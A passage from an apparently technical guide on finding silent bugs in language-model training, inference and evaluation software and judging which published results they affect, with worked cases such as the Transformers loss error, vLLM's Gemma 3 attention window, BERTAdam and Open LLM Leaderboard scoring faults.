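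In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) examined 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Colossal-AI and Megatron-LM, though only nine came from Megatron-LM. Wrong results were among the most common symptoms. In one case, Colossal-AI's data loader did not move on to the next batch, so the model kept receiving the same prompts. Nearly half of the repairs changed ten lines of code or fewer, and one DeepSpeed repair moved a single function call, but a small fix does not mean that the bug did little damage.

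All four samples include only bugs that someone reported or fixed, and Liu and colleagues also excluded issues that were still open. A fault that produces gibberish gets reported within days, but one that lowers a score by a point may never be reported, so the true share of subtle faults is probably higher than these studies suggest. When Zhang and colleagues searched PyTorch automatically, they found 31 silent bugs, 23 of which had been in the library for more than three years. A researcher can use the percentages from the four samples to decide where to look for bugs, but not to estimate how likely it is that her own results are wrong.

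### Tests that need only one implementation

The quickest test is still to decode the token IDs that the model received. Gu and colleagues traced a drop in Gemma 3's score in vLLM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to a missing beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Printing the first few token IDs should have revealed this.

Switching optional features off one at a time takes little more work, and developers did it in over 60% of the cases that Gu and colleagues studied. If a wrong answer disappears when our researcher turns off the engine's cache, compiled GPU code or compressed number format, she has narrowed the search to that feature.

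Next she runs invariance tests, also called metamorphic tests, in which she changes something that shouldn't affect the result and checks that the result stays the same. She can do this without knowing the right answer, because she only needs to know that two answers should match. These five tests cover most of her experiment.

| Change | What should stay the same | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
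| Split a training batch into more micro-batches | Loss and gradient | Wrong loss weighting or scaling |
| Run a prompt alone, then in a batch with longer prompts | Logits at the prompt's own tokens | Padding that affects the text |
| Replace the last token of a prompt | Logits at all earlier positions | Attention that can see later tokens |
| Process a text in one pass, then token by token with the cache | Logits at each position | Wrong or outdated cache entries |
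| Run the model on one GPU, then on two | Logits | Weights divided incorrectly |

The batch-splitting test, for example, exposes the Trainer's label-smoothing defect, because the defect made the gradient grow with the number of micro-batches. The test with two GPUs is important because in four of the 17 errors that Gu and colleagues reproduced, the symptom appeared when the user split the model across GPUs. A researcher who checks a small model on one GPU and then runs a large one on eight hasn't tested the multi-GPU code that her results depend on.

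The padding test is worth running on the exact model under study, because the same bug can change one model's outputs and leave another's unchanged. When software pads a short prompt on the left, it has to mask the padding in attention and start counting positions at the first real token. GPT-2 adds a trained vector for each position to the embeddings. If the code counts from the padding, a 10-token prompt padded to 50 tokens gets the vectors for positions 40 to 49 instead of 0 to 9, and its logits change. Llama would pass the test despite the same mistake, because rotary encoding depends only on the distance between tokens.

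Comparing logits is a better test for silent bugs than comparing text, because two runs can produce the same words from different logits, and a tie between two tokens can produce different words when nothing is wrong. The test inputs also have to be ones the change would affect, so a padding test needs prompts of very different lengths.

It is also sensible to check that a test can fail. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026), which describes training models with 8-bit numbers on NVIDIA chips, gives an example. The developers had an automatic check that compares results each time the trainer sends new weights to the inference engine. They lowered its tolerance to 0.000001, far below the normal reading of about 0.03, and confirmed that it stopped the run at the first transfer. Our researcher can do the same by breaking her own code on purpose, for instance by dividing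 the loss by the wrong number, and checking that her test reports it.

A related kind of test changes something that should affect the model's output and checks that it does. Jiang and colleagues give the example of raising the temperature, which should make generated text more random. If a researcher removes the system message and the logits stay exactly the same, the message never reached the model.

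Invariance tests can't reveal a fault that affects both runs equally. A model with the wrong activation function, or a prompt with two BOS tokens, gives consistent results however a researcher splits the batch or pads the text. Saving the logits for 20 prompts and rerunning the prompts after every library upgrade has a similar limit. Comparing the logits reveals any change in behaviour, but if the library already had a bug when the researcher saved them, the test treats the buggy output as correct.

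### Comparing with a reference implementation

To find a fault that affects every run, a researcher needs a second program that computes the same model. Giving both programs the same input and comparing their outputs is called differential testing. About 21% of vLLM's tests work this way, often with Transformers as the reference. The best reference is the code the model's developer used, because only that code defines what the weights were trained to do.

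The comparison is informative only if nothing else differs. TransformerLens advises adapter writers to load both models in FP32, turn off dropout, leave the weights unprocessed and use the plain "eager" version of attention on both sides, because the faster ones can mask bugs. The researcher should also pass both programs the same token IDs instead of the same text, so that a tokenizer difference doesn't look like a fault in the model. Then she takes the largest absolute difference between the two sets of logits.

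TransformerLens recommends testing with a single token first, then 5 to 10 tokens, then longer prompts. Most faults in its adapters show up with one token, and they are easier to locate with so little input. But a one-token test can miss a fault in the position encoding, and even a ten-token test can miss one in a sliding attention window of a thousand tokens.

Researchers can also compare whole training runs. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) examines whether programs written separately to the same specification learn in the same way. Earlier tools of this kind mostly compared single functions, generated networks or different modes of one library. Training adds random variation, so two correct programs won't produce identical training curves. Researchers need several runs of each program to see how much its results vary from run to run, as Limozin and colleagues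 did when they compared OpenRLHF with verl.

### Telling a bug from rounding

Two correct implementations of the same model rarely agree to the last digit. If the logits from two implementations differ by 0.0003, a researcher often can't tell from the size alone whether the cause is rounding or a small bug. TransformerLens reports typical values from its own tests for the largest difference between one of its adapters and the Hugging Face model.

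| Format and attention code | Usual largest difference |
|---|---|
| FP32, eager attention | Under 0.00005 |
| FP32, PyTorch's faster attention function | Under 0.0005 |
| BF16, eager attention | Under 0.01 |

In FP32 with eager attention, TransformerLens treats a difference of 0.0001 or more as suspicious. That limit is reasonably generous because it allows about 50 steps of accumulated rounding for values between 16 and 32, where FP32 numbers are about 0.000002 apart.

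The BF16 limit is strict, because neighbouring BF16 values between 2 and 4 are already about 0.016 apart. Two BF16 logits in that range or above therefore either match exactly or differ by more than 0.01. Such close agreement is realistic for TransformerLens because its new loader runs the Hugging Face model's own code. Outputs from two independently written programs will often differ by more than the limit even when neither has a bug, which is another reason to compare them in FP32.

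When a difference falls in the doubtful range, the researcher can run both programs in FP64, the 64-bit format. FP64 has 52 mantissa bits and FP32 has 23, so rounding errors shrink by a factor of about

$$2^{52-23} = 2^{29} \approx 5 \times 10^{8}.$$

If the difference of 0.0003 came from rounding, it should fall to around $6 \times 10^{-13}$ when both programs are run in double precision instead of single. If one program uses a slightly different formula, the difference stays at about 0.0003 at any precision. The gap between the exact and approximate forms of GELU, for instance, is the same in single and double precision. According to TransformerLens, rounding differences fall by about eight orders of magnitude, so the two causes are easy to distinguish.

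A model with 7 billion weights takes 56 GB in FP64, and some chips don't support the format. But the test needs only one prompt and can run on a CPU, and the researcher can shorten it by keeping only the first few layers of both models.

The FP64 check shows whether two programs compute the same formula, not whether a program's BF16 results are sound. Suppose a port stores token positions in the model's number format, as some early Gemma code did. FP64 represents every position exactly, so the difference between the programs would vanish and the researcher would attribute it to rounding. Her BF16 experiment would still round some neighbouring positions to the same value. One of the vLLM errors that Gu and colleagues reproduced was of this kind, a running total in BF16 that accumulated rounding errors as it grew.

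For these cases, Gu and colleagues compare the error of the program under test with the error that the reference makes when it runs in the same coarse format. If $T$ is the output of the program under test, $R$ the reference's output in the same format and $R_{32}$ the reference's output in FP32, the ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert T - R_{32} \rVert}{\lVert R - R_{32} \rVert},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the reference's BF16 output is at a distance of 2.0 from its FP32 output. If the other program's distance is 2.1, the ratio is 1.05 and the difference is ordinary rounding. If the distance is 9, the ratio is 4.5 and something else is wrong.

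Gu and colleagues measured the ratio for correct components in BF16 and in FP8, an 8-bit format. The median was between 0.86 and 1.09, and 99% of the values were below 1.41. The faulty components in their collection had ratios from 3.13 to more than 1,000, so they set the limit at 1.5. The gap is clear, but users had already noticed the errors in that collection. A bug whose error is independent of the rounding error and about the same size gives a ratio of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}$, or 1.41, and passes. Small bugs are easier to find with an FP32 comparison, though the ratio is better at finding faults that exist only in the coarse format.

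### From a failed comparison to a cause

The Gemma 3 error in vLLM shows how a researcher can trace a wrong result to a line of code. In the original model, every sixth layer attends to the whole text, and the others use a sliding attention window of 1,024 tokens. vLLM applied the window to every layer. Suppose the researcher knows none of this and has only a HellaSwag score that looks too low and a copy of the same model in Transformers.

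She starts with prompts of one token and then ten, in FP32, and the logits agree to within 0.00005. This rules out a wrong embedding scale or normalization constant, which would change the logits on any prompt. She then doubles the length repeatedly. The logits agree at 512 and 1,024 tokens but clearly disagree at 2,048. She tries lengths in between and finds that the disagreement starts just above 1,024. A fault that appears at a fixed length suggests a limit on attention or on positions.

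Next she records the residual stream after every block in both programs, on the 2,048-token prompt. The results match for blocks 0 to 4 and differ at block 5. They also differ at every later block, but those blocks receive wrong activations, so only the difference at block 5 is evidence about the cause.

She then looks inside block 5. The query, key and value vectors match, but the output of the attention layer doesn't, so the fault lies in how the layer combines them. TransformerLens links this pattern to attention heads divided into the wrong groups, but that would change the output even for a single token. A wrong rotary base is another common cause. It could first appear in block 5, since Gemma 3 uses a different base for the layers that see the whole text, but it would already disturb a ten-token prompt. An attention window wrongly applied to block 5 would explain why the error starts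 there and why it appears only in longer prompts. She checks the setting for block 5 in vLLM's code, finds a window where there should be none, removes it and repeats the comparison.

The fix should bring the long-prompt difference below the noise floor and restore the HellaSwag score. If the logits agree but the score stays low, there is a second fault elsewhere, as there was when vLLM's developers fixed its handling of Kimi K2.

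Real searches are slower, mainly because the two programs store the same quantities differently. In one model that Gu and colleagues show, vLLM's merged attention projection outputs 2,048 numbers per token. To compare them with Transformers, a tester has to join three vectors of 1,024, 512 and 512 numbers. Joining them in the wrong order produces a huge difference at that point but perfect agreement in the next component, whereas a real fault usually makes the later components differ too.

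If an older version of the library gave the right answer, a researcher may not need to look inside the model. She can test the version halfway between the good one and the bad one, then keep halving the remaining range until she finds the change that introduced the fault. vLLM's developers made 3,354 changes in 2024, and this method can search all of them in 12 tests. It works only if she has a short script that reliably reproduces the error, which is why developers put so much effort into writing one. Similarly, if a TransformerLens model's logits go wrong only after weight processing, she can switch off the processing steps one at a time to find the cause.

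### Automatic search for new bugs

Fuzzing is a way of looking for bugs in which a tool automatically generates and runs large numbers of test programs and reports any that behave wrongly. It works well for crashes, which are easy to recognize. To detect silent bugs, the tool also needs the correct result for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues got around this by reusing old bug reports. Their tool, TransFuzz, started from 7,466 past PyTorch issues. For each one, a language model recorded which function was faulty, what triggered the fault and how to recognize it. The tool then looked for functions that do similar work, assuming that similar functions have similar bugs, and had a language model adapt the test to each. This produced 35,909 test programs, and the language models cost $89.

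Many of the adapted tests were wrong, so TransFuzz filtered them. One old report described a bug in which PyTorch's multiplication gave different results when the user swapped the two numbers. TransFuzz adapted this test to the remainder function, where swapping the numbers should change the result, since 7 divided by 3 leaves 1 and 3 divided by 7 leaves 3. It removed cases like this by asking a language model further questions and giving it a record of what the test program had done. Even so, 28.58% of the silent bugs that TransFuzz reported were false alarms.

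The search found 79 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore, a library from Huawei. Of these, 48 were crashes and 31 were silent, and all the silent bugs were in PyTorch. Twelve of the 79 received entries in the public register of security vulnerabilities, but only one of the twelve was silent. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of the 31 silent bugs. Seven of the silent bugs only displayed a wrong message, so they don't threaten research results. Those that could affect results included a wrong gradient for the hardswish activation function and several functions for setting the random seed that misbehaved in compiled code.

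Even experts can find it hard to tell a silent bug from harmless numerical differences. TransFuzz found that a PyTorch attention function gave different gradients in compiled and ordinary mode. PyTorch's developers first gave the report high priority, but after long discussion they concluded that the differences were acceptable rounding caused by the compiler's optimizations.

TransFuzz tests PyTorch functions one or two at a time. It wouldn't find a chat template that doubles the BOS token or a Trainer that weights tokens wrongly, because every PyTorch function involved works correctly. It is also more likely to find bugs that resemble old ones. Researchers benefit from it mostly by keeping PyTorch up to date.

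### Automatic diagnosis

Ekka, a tool built by Gu and colleagues, starts from an error that someone has already noticed and can reproduce, and automates the search through the layers. It runs the model in both the faulty engine and a reference engine and records the output of every component. A language model then works out which components correspond and writes code to align their outputs. Ekka computes the error ratio for each component in the order they ran and reports the first one where the ratio rises above the limit and stays there. Requiring the ratio to stay above the limit screens out brief spikes caused by badly matched pairs of components.

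Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 errors from vLLM and SGLang whose causes developers had already established. Each system could name three possible causes per attempt. Ekka named the true cause among them 80% of the time with one attempt and 88% with five. With one attempt, it did 28% better than Mini-SWE-Agent and 34% better than OpenCode, two general-purpose coding agents. All three used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had the bug report, the code and a script that reproduced the error. The gain therefore came from the structured comparison, not a stronger model. A diagnosis cost about $30 on average.

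The benchmark favours errors that suit Ekka. Gu and colleagues chose faults in model definitions and GPU programs, and left out candidates that needed special hardware, very large models or particular timing. Ekka is less suitable for errors that depend on several requests arriving at once, because those errors don't produce a consistent difference that it can trace.

Ekka also diagnosed four "new" errors, and the developers confirmed all of them. Users had already reported the symptoms, so only the causes were new. They were the missing BOS token, a fault in how vLLM recorded GPU commands for the speech model Whisper, an attention program that gave Qwen 2 inconsistent output in SGLang, and a wrong normalization step in an image generator. One of the four, the Qwen 2 case, is also among the 17 benchmark errors. Four cases are few, but they are better evidence of practical use than the benchmark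 because nobody had selected them for having a known answer.

Other tools monitor a run in progress. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* describes four silent faults that reached a training run and the automatic checks that could detect them. An audit checked the settings partly against fixed rules and partly by querying the inference engine. A numerical check ran at each transfer of weights. A third check looked for general symptoms, such as answers that all hit the length limit. Only the audit's query to the engine exposed one of the faults, because the settings satisfied the rules. Another would have escaped without the numerical check. The symptom check covered the other two and was the only one that didn't require the developers to predict what might go wrong. On one model, the per-transfer checks and the 8-bit conversion together added 4 seconds, about 1% of the time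 for a training step.

### When the reference has the same error

Every comparison between two programs, by hand or with Ekka, assumes that the reference is right. If both programs have the same error, their outputs match, the FP64 difference is tiny and the error ratio is close to 1. Jiang and colleagues warn that vLLM's tests can let through a fault from Transformers because they treat Transformers' output as correct. The comparison is even weaker when vLLM takes a model's definition directly from Transformers, because much of the same code then runs on both sides.

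The exact GELU in the early Gemma ports is the clearest example. A researcher could have compared three or four libraries, found excellent agreement and still had the wrong activation function. Only comparing the ports with Google's JAX code, or noticing the difference in the formulas, would have revealed the error. When choosing a reference, whether a library's programmers worked from the model developer's code or copied another port therefore matters more than the library's popularity.

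If the developer's code isn't available, the loss comparison that shows whether a model needs a BOS token can serve as a rough substitute. Training adjusted the weights to make the loss low with the developer's version of the calculation, so a port that calculates something differently will usually have a higher loss on ordinary text. For example, if a model's rotary base could be either 10,000 or 1,000,000, and one setting gives a much lower loss on the same passages, that setting is almost certainly right.

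This test works for mistakes that hurt the model's predictions, such as a wrong base or a missing softcap, but it is much weaker for mistakes with small effects. Replacing one form of GELU with the other might change the loss by less than BF16 rounding does, and the wrong form could even give a slightly lower loss on some passages. If the two losses are practically equal, the choice hardly affects what the model predicts on that kind of text. It may still affect individual activations, as OpenAI's neuron data showed, so a study of single neurons needs the developer's own code or a written statement of which function they used.

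## Working out which published results a known bug affects

Suppose our researcher published her fine-tuning experiment in the summer of 2024 and learned in October that the Trainer had weighted her tokens wrongly. Rerunning the study would take weeks, and readers who want to check it may not have her data. She and her readers can usually narrow the problem much faster by asking four questions in order. Did the study use an affected version of the library? Were the settings that trigger the bug on? Did the bug affect the compared conditions differently? Is the bug's effect large compared with the reported difference?

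A result is exposed if the study used an affected version of the library with the settings that trigger the bug. An exposed result can still be right. The comparison between conditions still holds if the bug shifts all of them equally, and a bug that moves a score by half a point can't account for a ten-point gap.

### Applying the questions to the loss error

The Transformers version is not always enough to tell whether a run had the bug. Version 4.46.0 was the first release with the fix, but some models kept their old loss code for longer. Hugging Face also told users who wanted the fix immediately to install the development branch, where the code can change while the version label stays the same. Two runs from that October could therefore report the same version and compute different losses. Papers that used another training library need a separate check, since OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory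 still had the error in April 2026.

The error also occurred only if the researcher used gradient accumulation or, as muellerzr points out, several GPUs, and her micro-batches had unequal numbers of target tokens. A paper that gives only "batch size 32" doesn't show whether she used accumulation, because 32 could mean one full batch or 32 micro-batches of a single example. If the token counts were all equal, she doesn't need to check further.

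Otherwise she has to look at what she compared. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the scores that two conditions would get with correct code, and $b_A$ and $b_B$ the amounts by which the bug shifts them. Her paper reports

$$(s_A + b_A) - (s_B + b_B) = (s_A - s_B) + (b_A - b_B),$$

so the bug affects the comparison only through $b_A - b_B$. If she compared two learning rates on the same conversations in the same micro-batches, both runs gave each token the same wrong weight. The two shifts are then probably similar, and the error largely cancels. She can keep her conclusion about the learning rate, but she shouldn't set either score beside one from another lab's paper.

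Comparing two datasets is riskier. Suppose the replies in one are all about the same length, so each update has two micro-batches of 100 target tokens. The other mixes short and long replies, and its micro-batches have 20 and 180 tokens. The bug leaves the token weights in the uniform dataset correct, but in the mixed one, a token in the small micro-batch counts nine times as much as a token in the large one. If the uniform dataset produces the better model, the researcher might conclude that replies of equal length teach more, even though the bug distorted the token weights only in the mixed dataset.

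The best available measurement of the effect's size comes from Limozin and colleagues, who gained 0.6 to 0.8 points on mathematics benchmarks by repairing the loss. An error of that size can't explain a 10-point gap between her two datasets, but it could explain most of a one-point gap. Their figure comes from one model and one dataset, so it is a weak guide to the effect on data with very uneven lengths. She can get a better estimate by rerunning only the comparison in which the token counts differ most, with several random seeds for each condition. If her conclusion holds there, it probably also holds for the comparisons in which the token counts differ less.

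### When a method compensates for the bug

A bug shared by all the compared methods does not cancel out if one of them happens to repair the damage. This happened with BERT, a Google model that many researchers fine-tuned for classification before today's chat models existed.

The version of Adam in Google's BERT code, known as BERTAdam, left out the correction for starting the running averages at zero. At update $t$, its steps were too large by a factor of

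$$\frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}.$$

With the usual settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the steps are 3.2 times the intended size at the first update, 6.5 times at the tenth and 1.3 times at the thousandth. RTE, a dataset of about 2,500 sentence pairs, gives only 234 updates in three passes with a batch size of 32. All of those steps are more than twice the intended size, and the last is still 2.2 times. In a run of many thousands of updates, the error hardly matters.

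Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, list six other packages, including Transformers, that copied the omission of Adam's bias correction. They fine-tuned the large version of BERT on each of four small datasets, 50 times with the correction and 50 times without it. Without it, 48% of the runs on RTE ended below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing. On MNLI, a much larger dataset, the correction made no difference. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found the same benefit in the large BERT and in ALBERT, and a smaller one in RoBERTa. The small BERT was already stable without the correction. A study is therefore most at risk if it briefly fine-tuned a large model on little data.

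The library's version number is a poor guide to whether this bug affects a result. Zhang and Wu's team reports in a footnote, apparently about Transformers, that the default changed to the corrected optimizer on 11 July 2019. But Mosbach's team, working with Transformers in 2020, still used the uncorrected optimizer for its baseline because the published BERT recipe used it. Anyone else who followed the recipe closely would have done the same.

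Mosbach's team ran the old recipe, an existing remedy called Mixout and its own new recipe with 25 random seeds each. Mixout randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during training. The new recipe restores the correction and trains for 20 passes over the data instead of 3. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, with the best run in brackets. Scores are correlation for CoLA, F1 for MRPC and accuracy for RTE.

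| Dataset | Old recipe | Mixout | New recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 ± 4.5 (67.5) | 65.3 ± 7.9 (74.4) | 67.3 ± 2.7 (71.1) |
| MRPC | 84.0 ± 3.9 (91.2) | 87.8 ± 3.8 (91.8) | 90.3 ± 0.8 (91.7) |
| CoLA | 45.6 ± 25.6 (64.6) | 51.9 ± 20.9 (64.0) | 62.1 ± 1.8 (65.3) |

On RTE, the old recipe's average was worse than always choosing the more common answer, which scores 53%. The best runs differ much less than the averages, and Mixout has the best single run on RTE. Researchers at the time often trained many models and kept the one that did best on validation data, which hid most of the failures. The new recipe changes two things, so the table doesn't show how much the correction contributes by itself.

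Small training sets, which researchers had commonly blamed for the instability, caused trouble mainly because they led to short runs. Mosbach's team cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and trained for as many updates as on the full data. The failures almost disappeared, with one failed run on CoLA and none on the other two datasets.

Zhang and Wu's team also retested four published remedies with the corrected optimizer, using 20 seeds each. Only fine-tuning on MNLI first still clearly helped, raising accuracy on RTE from 69.5% to 81.8%. Mixout and a method that gives lower layers a smaller learning rate helped inconsistently. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values gave 69.6% on RTE, practically the same as doing nothing, although an earlier paper had found that it stabilized training. The team suspects that these other three remedies had mostly been easing the problem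 that the uncorrected optimizer created.

The bug lowered the baseline by a large $b_B$ and the remedy by a smaller $b_A$, so the remedy gained an advantage even though both ran the same faulty code. For the loss error, our researcher should therefore be suspicious of any method that changes the length or grouping of her examples, because it could also change the weights that the bug assigns.

### Bugs in scoring code

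A faulty scoring program affects even a perfectly trained model. The best-documented case comes from image generation, where researchers rank models by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through a fixed neural network and compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu - \hat\mu \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma + \hat\Sigma - 2(\Sigma\hat\Sigma)^{1/2}\right).$$

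Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones, and a lower score is better. The Inception network it uses takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so larger images must be shrunk first. A sound resizing method averages over a wider area the more it shrinks an image. The resizing functions in two popular FID programs, one for PyTorch and one for TensorFlow, always averaged over the same small area, which turned fine detail into jagged artifacts.

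Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, shrank one set of face photographs with both kinds of resizing function and measured the FID between the results. Because the photographs were the same, the score should have been close to 0, but with the PyTorch function it was 4.36. Recent methods' scores on this dataset usually differed by less than 1 point.

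The size of the error depended on whether the same function resized the real and generated images. The image generator StyleGAN2 scored 2.98 when the correct function resized both sets. When the PyTorch function resized both, the score was 2.75, so most of the error cancelled. When the correct function resized the real images and the PyTorch function resized the generated ones, the score was 7.45. This mismatch can easily occur when one group publishes precomputed statistics for the real images and another processes its own output with a different program.

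A comparison that uses the faulty function consistently can still pick the wrong model. Parmar and colleagues scored an image-translation model at successive points in training, and also several StyleGAN2 models trained on only 2,000 images. In both cases, the choice of resizing function could change which one scored best. They didn't recheck published rankings, so their work doesn't show how many papers picked the wrong model.

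The Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, gives better counts because one organization could score every model again. In 2023 users noticed that its score for Meta's LLaMA on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was far below the one in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* ran eight models through three programs that score MMLU. The original program picks the most probable of the four answer letters. HELM, from Stanford, checks whether the model's most likely next token is the right letter. The LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the whole answers, letter and text together.

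LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original program and 48.8% with the harness, while Falcon-40B scored 55.8% and 52.7%, so the harness reversed their order. Seven of the eight models in the full table rank differently under the two programs. The harness lowered the scores of the strongest models and raised those of the weakest, so subtracting a constant wouldn't have corrected the ranking. Whether this was a bug is debatable, since scoring whole answers is a reasonable design, but the harness's score had the same name as Meta's and measured something different.

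Later that year, the leaderboard added DROP, a test of reasoning about paragraphs, and most models scored below 10 out of 100. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* traced this to two faults. The scoring code didn't recognize a correct number if a line break followed it, and the harness stopped each answer at the first full stop, so 12.25 was cut to 12 and no model got a decimal answer right. Good models also lost points because they went on to write the next question. In the thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user had reported a Mistral 7B answer that began with the correct 10 and still scored badly.

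Hugging Face had saved the models' answers, so it could cut each one at the first line break and score it again without running any model. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other tests. But rescoring couldn't restore the missing text in answers that had been stopped too early, and Hugging Face estimated that more than half of the examples needed a fresh run. Since the previous full update of the leaderboard had taken 8 years of GPU time, it removed DROP from the leaderboard instead.

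In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the faulty program that marked answers to hard mathematics problems on its Open LLM Leaderboard. The old program looked for one particular closing sentence and missed correct answers in other forms, such as a number in a LaTeX box. It also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. The symptom had been visible since at least July 2024, when invalid-access pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* (2024) that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a strong model, had scored only 2.72 on these problems.

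Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports a re-evaluation of all 3,751 models. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 of the 1,324 problems. The increase mattered mainly because models gained unequally. The scores of Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek's models, which usually put answers in boxes, almost tripled. The top 20 on the mathematics test changed almost completely. In the overall ranking, which averages several tests, the top four models kept their places, while many others rose by 200 places or more. Researchers who chose a base model from the mathematics ranking before the re-evaluation have a much weaker justification than those who chose from the overall top four.

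### Searching code for exposed projects

Someone who can't rerun experiments can still count how many projects contain a bug. Tanel Pärnamaa did this in 2021 for an error in how PyTorch programs load images. To save time, a program can start several worker processes that prepare images in parallel, but each worker began with a copy of the same NumPy random number generator state. With four workers, the first four batches therefore got the same random crops or brightness changes. By default, the workers also restarted from the same state in every pass through the data.

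Pärnamaa downloaded more than 100,000 GitHub repositories that import PyTorch and kept the projects that define their own dataset, use NumPy's random numbers in several workers, and have code simple enough for a program to analyse. More than 95% of those projects had the fault, as did PyTorch's own tutorial and the published code for an OpenAI paper on image generation. Most PyTorch projects don't combine a custom dataset with NumPy's random numbers in several workers, so the figure doesn't apply to PyTorch projects as a whole.

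The scan counted projects that contain the bug but didn't measure how much it changed their results. Pärnamaa writes that the effect on performance is minimal in some projects and severe in others, but didn't rerun the published experiments. Data is usually reshuffled between passes, which probably limits the harm because an image doesn't get the same crop every time. Nobody has counted how many conclusions changed because of the bug.

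The documentation had described this behaviour for some time. In the PyTorch forum thread *Random seed is reset inside DataLoader?*, a user said they had reported it to the developers and the verdict was "not a bug, just a gotcha". PyTorch later changed its code so that the workers get different NumPy seeds. Authors can also search their old projects automatically with Semgrep, a program that scans source code. Its rule *numpy-in-pytorch-datasets* flags any use of NumPy's random number generator inside a PyTorch dataset. The rule doesn't check whether the project used several workers, so the author still has to look at the settings.

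### Reruns after the October 2024 fix

No published study appears to have rerun an earlier paper's experiment with the October 2024 loss fix as the only change and reported whether the paper's conclusion held, though two papers come close.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models to follow instructions, traced a problem in development largely to the Transformers loss. The team switched to summing the token losses without dividing by any count, which gives every token in an update equal weight. To find good settings, it then fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on the data from its previous release, Tülu 2, with different losses, learning rates and numbers of passes. The summed loss with a learning rate of 0.000005 and two passes worked best. These runs don't show whether any claim about Tülu 2 was wrong.

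Limozin and colleagues reran supervised baselines and concluded, as their paper's title says, that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning outperforms methods that mix the two. Most of the improvement in their baseline came from repairing DeepSpeed rather than the loss. A rival method scoring 51 would have beaten both the faulty baseline (48.3) and a baseline with only the loss repaired, but it would have lost to the fully repaired one (54.0).

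The lack of reruns is unsurprising, because repeating a training run costs as much as the original did and a paper confirming an old conclusion attracts little interest. Their absence doesn't show that the bug was harmless, though the measured gain of less than a point gives little reason to think it overturned many large effects. The results most in doubt are small differences between datasets with very different reply lengths.

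### Corrections without a full rerun

Researchers who find a bug after an experiment can sometimes correct the numbers. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) describes a way to estimate, with little compute, how much gradients vary between training examples. Its largest experiment trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 8 GPUs. The estimates were a constant factor lower than those from an established method, and the researchers first assumed that their approximation failed in larger models. They then found a bug that had shrunk every gradient norm by a constant factor. They had no budget for another run, so they multiplied the results by the factor and said so in the paper.

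Rescaling the results by a single factor is a reasonable correction because the bug scaled everything equally. But the researchers took that factor from the comparison with the established method, which forces the overall sizes to match. The corrected results can still show that the two methods rise and fall together during training, but not that the new method gets the overall size right.

If a bug changes the direction of the gradient, multiplying by a correction factor cannot repair the results. *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* (2026) discloses such a case in a model that runs the same layers several times. To save memory, training computes the gradient through only the last few loops. During the earlier loops, PyTorch's automatic mixed precision cached 16-bit copies of the weights that were not connected to the gradient computation. The later loops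 reused these copies, so the looped weights received almost no gradient, and the gradient the study was measuring was 87% wrong.

The researchers invalidated that study, which they had already scored. Every later job compares the gradient in training precision with one in full precision before training starts. The paper also describes a smaller error, in which cosine similarities summed in FP32 over about 140 million weights came out too high by 0.004 to 0.007. One reached 1.017, which revealed the error because a cosine can't exceed 1.

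### What a paper has to record

How much work a correction takes depends on where the bug was and what the authors saved.

| Where the bug was | Records that help | What the authors have to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring program | Complete raw answers | Scoring only, unless the answers stopped too early |
| Tokenizer or chat template | Token IDs of every prompt, and the weights | Prompts whose tokens change |
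| Inference engine or number format | Token IDs, weights and engine settings | All generation, then scoring |
| Training code | Data in order, loss masks, settings and random seeds | Training and everything after it |

Most of these records take little space. If our researcher trained on 46,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, the token IDs take 92 MB at four bytes each. The loss mask and the grouping into micro-batches add little to that. Anyone with these records can work out how strongly the loss bug distorted each update, without having to train anything.

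Papers should also give the exact commit, the identifier of one state of the code, for each library. Hugging Face published the commits of the harness and HELM with its MMLU comparison. This was necessary because volunteers rewrote the harness's MMLU test while Hugging Face was preparing the post, so "MMLU, using the harness" refers to two different scores from the same year.

A saved configuration should include the defaults as well as the settings the author typed. A reader can't tell from "Adam with a learning rate of 0.00002" whether a BERT study used bias correction. The easiest way to record this is to have the program write out every setting at the start of the run, after the libraries have filled in their defaults. Saving the score for every seed is also useful, because a reader can't see the 48% failure rate in the BERT study from the best of its 50 results alone.

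When authors learn of a bug, they can publish a short erratum that identifies the commit and the triggering setting, lists the comparisons the bug could have distorted, and gives the new numbers or explains why nobody has computed them. This is useful even if the bug could have affected the results and nobody has rerun the experiments, because readers otherwise have to guess, and most will assume that either all of the results are fine or none of them are.

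### Changing a default

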